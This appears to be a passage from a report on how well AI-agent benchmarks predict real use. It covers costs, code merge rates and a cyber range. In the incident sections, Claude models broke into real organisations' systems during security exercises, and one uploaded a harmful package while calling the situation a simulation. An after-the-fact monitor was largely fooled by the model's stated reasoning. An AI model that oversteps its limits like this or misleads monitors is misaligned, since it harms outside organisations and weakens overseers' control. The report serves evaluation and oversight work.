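| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 of 240 |

Some of the rise by July came from a better set-up. By then, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor when it needed one, and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was usually $50 per project, but $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. A company that gives an agent less time or money may get worse results.

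A rough calculation shows why an agent's success rate matters more than its rank. The projects cost their original clients an average of $600. Suppose a company pays $150 for an agent's attempt and hires a freelancer for $600 whenever the attempt fails. At Fable 5's success rate, the average cost is $655, so the company would do better to hire the freelancer from the start. At Fable 5.2's rate, it is about $502. The agent saves money only if its success rate is above 25%. Both models ranked first in their time, so the company could not have told from rank alone which one met that threshold.

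That calculation assumes the company can recognise bad work at no cost. But somebody has to review every project, because the company doesn't know in advance which 41% will be good. With Fable 5.2, the company would save money only if each review cost less than $98.

On the RLI, agents are no less likely to succeed at projects that took a professional longer, so the company can't rely on giving its agent the shorter ones either. Agents finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they fail at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. The company would have to learn from experience which kinds of project its agent can handle.

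Brand and Burnham describe what the RLI, GDPval and a third test, APEX-Agents, leave out. In all three, the agent receives one set of instructions and returns one set of results, but real clients change their minds, answer questions and comment on drafts. The instructions and files for the RLI and GDPval contain everything the agent needs and little else, whereas an employee has to find the relevant files among many others. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files, but its tasks are still separate from a company's wider policies and plans.

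Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores wouldn't show that agents can replace whole jobs. They expect people to spend less time doing the work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. That is a reasonable reading, since the tests measure the work that comes after somebody has written a clear brief.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Software projects offer a more direct check, because maintainers regularly decide whether to accept other people's code. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench solutions that had passed the tests. If the same were true of an agent that scored 80%, maintainers would merge only about 40% of its solutions.

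The unmerged half of the work may still be useful, since a human contributor would usually get comments from the maintainer and submit a better version. But for a team that wants to accept an agent's code without reading it, the merge rate is the more relevant number.

Cognition, which makes coding agents, designed FrontierCode 2.0 to address this problem by grading a code change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in Anthropic's November comparison. Earlier models had passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified, but the two benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap between the scores doesn't isolate the effect of the stricter standard.

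When a maintainer accepts an agent's change, they are judging only that change at that time. Their acceptance doesn't show whether the code will cause trouble six months later, or whether the agent would notice that a requested feature was a bad idea. A company could track both by recording which accepted changes it later had to repair or remove.

### A simulated network without defenders

Security tests show how much the missing parts of a scenario can matter. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or agents practise attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes results from the hardest range so far at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. The range imitates the well-protected network of a fictional research company and, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, has no deliberately planted way in.

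*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

These are remarkable results, but Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several ways in which the test differed from a real attack:

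- The range had automated protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion.
- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, which the public versions have.
- A set-up error gave the models better starting access than AISI had intended.
- Some of the usual security features were off for technical reasons.
- The network was small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the old equipment that real companies accumulate.

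Most of these differences made the attack easier, though old equipment and careless users would probably help an attacker. AISI also notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. The 12 successes in 12 runs therefore don't give a success rate against real companies. All 12 runs also used the same network, so they show that the result is repeatable there but are little evidence about other networks.

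How much these gaps matter depends on what the reader wants to decide. For a company defending its network, one success in a realistic scenario is enough to show that such attacks are possible, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their defences. A company that wanted to use the same agent to test its own security would need to know how often the agent succeeds on networks like its own, and whether it reliably stays within the systems it has permission to attack.

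### Tests that reached real systems

That second concern became real in 2026. In its September assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. One outside partner had built all the exercises, and the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its public versions.

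One of the models involved, an internal research model, eventually identified its target as real and stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to a public software repository while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real.

Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. It found no sign that they pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they had done. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack.

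The incidents are relevant to readiness because Anthropic had audited these models before release without finding signs of misbehaviour this severe. None of its tests had combined an exercise that couldn't be solved within its limits with mixed signs of whether the environment was real. Anthropic has since added such tests but expects that other gaps remain.

The incidents were also rare. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of runs in which it thought a model might have gone online, and found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, or about one run in 23,500. This suggests that a few hundred scenarios could easily miss such behaviour, though the figure isn't a true failure rate because many of the models may never have reached the internet. The first search also missed some records, including those of the fourth incident.

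Anthropic also describes a choice that any company comparing two versions of an agent might face. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had practised on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits. The version without this training did slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it, and now considers leaving out the training a mistake. The test results couldn't establish whether the released version was as safe as the other.

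### When a model recognises a test, or thinks it does

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic lists this as one reason testing will become harder as models improve. If it happened on a leaderboard, the safety scores would be too high, and repeating the runs wouldn't reveal the error.

The incidents also point to the opposite problem, that a model may behave worse in a test because it thinks nothing there is real. When Anthropic recreated the security exercise in a simulation, the model had described the situation as fake in some way in every run with a severely harmful action. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its runs with such an action. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

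In the recreated exercise, the models correctly believed they were in a simulation, so the 82% in the table above may overstate how often Mythos 5 would do harm in a situation it accepted as real. The result still matters, because the same model had wrongly made the same assumption on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the record of that run to make the surroundings look more real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous.

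Training may contribute to the problem. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to treat ambiguous situations as simulations too. An airline that tests its agent only with invented customers could face a similar problem. It could make the scenarios more realistic, but it would also need to compare the agent's behaviour in them with its behaviour when handling real requests under supervision.

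### What organisations ask for besides scores

In October 2025, more than 40 experts from government, universities, industry and civil society met in Washington to discuss how to evaluate agents. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises their conclusions. The experts agreed that benchmarks can't replace tests in the setting where an organisation will use the agent, and recommended limited pilots, deliberate attempts to make the agent fail, and monitored trials with real users.

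They also called for research on predictive validity, meaning how well test results forecast performance in use. This is the main gap in the evidence on both sides. If a company tried five agents on its own work and published their failure rates next to their leaderboard ranks, that would be more direct evidence than another benchmark. Until more companies do this, neither side can show whether rankings are useful.

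Companies that use agents tend to keep people closely involved. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 cases in detail. It found that 74% of the agents in use depended mainly on human evaluation and 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. These figures are from 2025, when agents were weaker, so companies may have loosened the limits since.

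After reading a leaderboard, an airline's cheapest next step is to test the agent on requests the airline has already handled. It knows what its staff did with them and can include common cases in the right proportions. The agent could then propose actions on live requests, without being able to change anything, while clerks compare its proposals with their own decisions. The airline would let the agent act only after this trial, perhaps starting with seat changes, which are easy to reverse.

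In its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US standards agency NIST asks organisations to demonstrate performance under conditions similar to those of actual use, and to document how far their results apply beyond the conditions they tested. The framework doesn't set a pass mark, so each organisation has to decide how much risk it will accept.

Work on standards specifically for agents is more recent. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to help agents operate securely and work with one another. MLCommons, an industry group known for its benchmarks, announced in June 2025 that it was developing a standard for evaluating agent reliability. Common methods would make scores easier to compare, but buyers would still need to test an agent on their own systems.

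Monitors also need testing. Anthropic checked whether its existing monitors would have caught the incidents, and found that the filters on its public models would have blocked the three it studied in depth. But a monitor that reviews records afterwards would probably have missed the run by Mythos 5, because the model's stated reasoning led the monitor to treat everything in the run as unreal. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when the records included that reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed it. An airline that relies on an AI monitor should therefore test whether an agent's explanations stop the monitor from flagging mistakes, for example by giving it records of known mistakes with plausible explanations attached.

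Incident reports are valuable because they include situations that nobody thought to test, but early reports can be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. After a longer investigation, Anthropic decided that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed. It has since given METR access to records and staff for an independent investigation. A company that uses agents can prepare for a similar investigation by keeping complete logs and deciding in advance who will review a serious failure.

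### Why more autonomy needs more evidence

Staufer and colleagues describe autonomy by what the user still has to do. At the lowest level, the user operates the agent step by step. At higher levels, the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant, then someone who only approves decisions, and finally an observer. As the user does less, more of the agent's mistakes reach customers.

Suppose the airline will accept one wrong cancellation in 10,000 requests. If the agent acts alone, its failure rate must be that low, and showing this takes about 30,000 independent runs without a failure. If a clerk reviews every cancellation and catches 99% of the mistakes, the agent may fail once in 100 requests, and about 300 runs without a failure are enough. If the clerk catches only 90%, the agent may fail once in 1,000 requests, and the airline needs about 3,000 runs.

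The airline also needs to measure the clerks' catch rate, which it can do by slipping known mistakes in among the real proposals. If clerks catch 300 out of 300, they probably miss fewer than 1%. The airline should repeat the check periodically, because people who approve hundreds of correct proposals in a row may stop reading them carefully. Tabassi and colleagues also warn that an agent can act faster than people can review its work. When that happens, the clerk must either slow the agent down or approve actions without reading them.

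An agent's permissions matter as much as its supervision. An agent that can only read bookings can still leak private data, but it can't cancel a passenger's flight. If an airline uses ordinary software to limit the agent's refunds to $100, it only needs to show that the limit works, which takes much less testing than showing that the agent never tries to pay more.

Longer tasks also reduce the value of approval at the start. Each run in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and a person who had approved the original exercise would have had no reason to expect what happened later. An airline using an agent overnight would want evidence about how the agent behaves after many hours, after repeated failures, and when the job turns out to be impossible. The 50 airline scenarios in τ-bench provide almost no evidence of this because each is a single customer conversation.
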